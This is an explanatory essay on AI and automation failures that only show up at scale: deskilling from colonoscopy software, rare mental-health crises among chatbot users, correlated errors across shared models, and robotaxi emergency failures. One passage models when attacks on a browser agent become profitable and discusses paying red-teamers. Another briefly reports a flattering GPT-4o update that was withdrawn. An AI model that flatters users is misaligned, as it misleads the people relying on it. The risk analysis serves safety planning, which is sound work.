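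Training may matter too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study, found that doctors who had learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies.

Even if the Polish result is right, patients may still gain overall. In two randomised trials, the software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 9 to 14 percentage points. If the gain is 9 points when the software is on and the loss is 6 points when it is off, a clinic would detect adenomas in more patients overall if it used the software in more than 40% of colonoscopies. Newer studies have raised doubts about the benefit in everyday practice, so the threshold could be higher. The loss would matter most if the software failed at many hospitals on the same day.

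### Crises too rare for a preview

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

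A preview with 1,000 users would include an average of 0.7 people a week with signs of psychosis or mania, and in half of all weeks it would include none. It would include about 1.5 with signs of suicidal planning. These averages assume that the preview's users resemble the public.

Such small shares are also hard to measure. If the detection software wrongly flags one user in 1,000, its false alarms will outnumber the real cases of psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautioned that small changes in its method could alter the estimates significantly.

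The estimates of how many people in crisis use ChatGPT do not show how many are in crisis because of it. About one American adult in 20 seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many in danger. A chatbot might make a crisis worse, help someone through it or have no effect, and a single week's figures could look the same in all three cases.

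To distinguish these possibilities, a company could compare two versions of a model on randomly chosen groups of users, as in a gradual release. Suppose the worse version raises the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%. The company would need about 600,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI could do this with well under 1% of its users, but a small company might not have enough users.

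The groups would also have to stay on their versions for months if the harm builds up slowly. That would be hard to justify if the company already suspected one version was harmful, as with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

A comparison between versions can't reveal a harm that both versions cause, and smaller studies can help only with effects common enough to show up in them. In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks and were randomly assigned to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used it more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. But people chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. Loneliness can be studied with 1,000 people because everyone can report some level of it, but psychosis is too rare to study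 with so few.

### Attackers who wait for a bigger target

Criminals had little reason to attack Claude for Chrome during its small preview, but an agent becomes a more profitable target as it gains users. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop, works on one user in 1,000 and brings in $100 each time it works. That is an average of 10 cents per user. A preview with 1,000 users would bring in $100, so the attack wouldn't be worth developing. It would break even at 500,000 users and bring in $1 million at 10 million users.

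The rule of three doesn't work for such attacks, because their rate depends on decisions people have not yet made. Attackers may also change their methods whenever the developer blocks one.

A developer can get some evidence earlier by paying people to attack the system before criminals have a reason to. The reward has to reflect what an attack will be worth after release. In this example, a $100 reward would match the attack's value during the preview, but a skilled attacker could expect far more by keeping the method secret until the agent had millions of users.

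### Many institutions, one model

When many institutions use the same model, they share its mistakes. Suppose a patient with a tumour has a scan read at one hospital and asks for a second opinion at another. If the hospitals use different models that each miss 10% of tumours, and the models' mistakes are independent, both will miss the tumour 1% of the time. If they use the same model on the same scan, both will miss it 10% of the time. Each hospital's accuracy figures would be the same in both cases, so neither could find the problem by checking its own records.

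Buying models from different companies protects against shared mistakes less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Companies often train their models on similar data, so some overlap in mistakes is likely.

A shared supplier can also fail all its customers at once, as when Anthropic disconnected every customer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Organisations that had kept a second supplier could continue some of their work.

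Smith and Wansley (2026) make a similar case for competition between robotaxi companies. If hackers force one company to take its cars off the road, a rival can carry the stranded passengers, and companies with different defences are harder to disable at the same time. They worry that the high cost of entering the business could leave many cities with only one company. But a rival fleet would need spare cars to be much use as a backup, and on July 4 more cars would only have added to the gridlock.

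During a trial, an institution usually still has its old procedures and people who know how to use them, so a failure of the new system does limited damage. The danger grows as the institution dismisses those people or lets their skills lapse. A hospital could measure its dependence by switching the software off for one day each quarter, with extra doctors on duty. It would be less efficient on those days, but it would learn whether its staff could manage if the software failed without warning.

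### Finding the failures earlier

Several experts thought the blackout failure was foreseeable. "California loses power all the time", Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Smith says he and Wansley had already called for emergency planning that allowed for overwhelmed remote staff. San Francisco also had a direct warning on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response, according to SFMTA. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

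The cheapest test would have been a load simulation, which would have needed a few engineers and no cars. Waymo could have taken its records of requests from an ordinary day, multiplied them by five or ten, and checked how long each car would wait. The simulation would have depended on good guesses about how often cars would need help in a blackout, but Waymo could have drawn some figures from the smaller outages and tried a range of guesses to find when a queue would form.

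The company could have tested those guesses in a drill with real cars, and it wouldn't have needed a full fleet if it also reduced the staff. With 50 cars on a closed course and three workers answering them, the rates in the earlier example would leave 20 cars stopped at any moment, for more than three minutes each. The drill would also show whether a worker under pressure really takes 30 seconds. It would show much less about how the jam spreads through a city's traffic, which would need a simulation of the streets.

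Koopman has suggested going further, with "a full-dress rehearsal in San Francisco" (Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*). Closing streets and taking emergency crews off their normal work would be expensive, so a city could hold a full rehearsal only rarely. Parts of the rehearsal would cost much less. If firefighters had spent an afternoon in a Waymo depot trying to move cars by hand, they might well have found the fault in the overrides before July 4.

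Drills are an imperfect test because people who know one is under way will answer the phone faster, and because no drill can reproduce 100,000 people trying to go home or the fear after an earthquake. Unannounced drills would help with the first problem. For the second, a company can learn from real events while its fleet is small, if it uses what happens when 30 cars stall to estimate what would happen if 300 did.

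San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans, tested in tabletop exercises and sometimes on the road, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. Cummings and Koopman both want companies to meet extra conditions above a certain fleet size (Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). This seems right, because the table of queues shows that a fleet running the same software can be safe at 500 cars and unmanageable at 2,000. Regulators would need to know how many remote workers a company has and how often its cars need them. Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars at a city hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

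Detecting slow effects takes a long study more than a large one. The Norwegian study needed only 13 doctors, but it ran from November 2021 to June 2025. Few companies would delay a product that long, and by the end the software under study may be out of date. Companies can instead release the product and keep following its first users. If 10,000 people start a year before everyone else, and a harm takes two years to develop, it will appear in them a year before it reaches most other users.

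The company will still need to compare users with people who don't have the product, and those people become hard to find once anyone can sign up. Hospitals can avoid this problem by drawing lots for the order in which they get a new system, so that those still waiting serve as the comparison group. This adds little work if they were going to install it one at a time anyway, but someone has to arrange it before the first hospital switches the system on.
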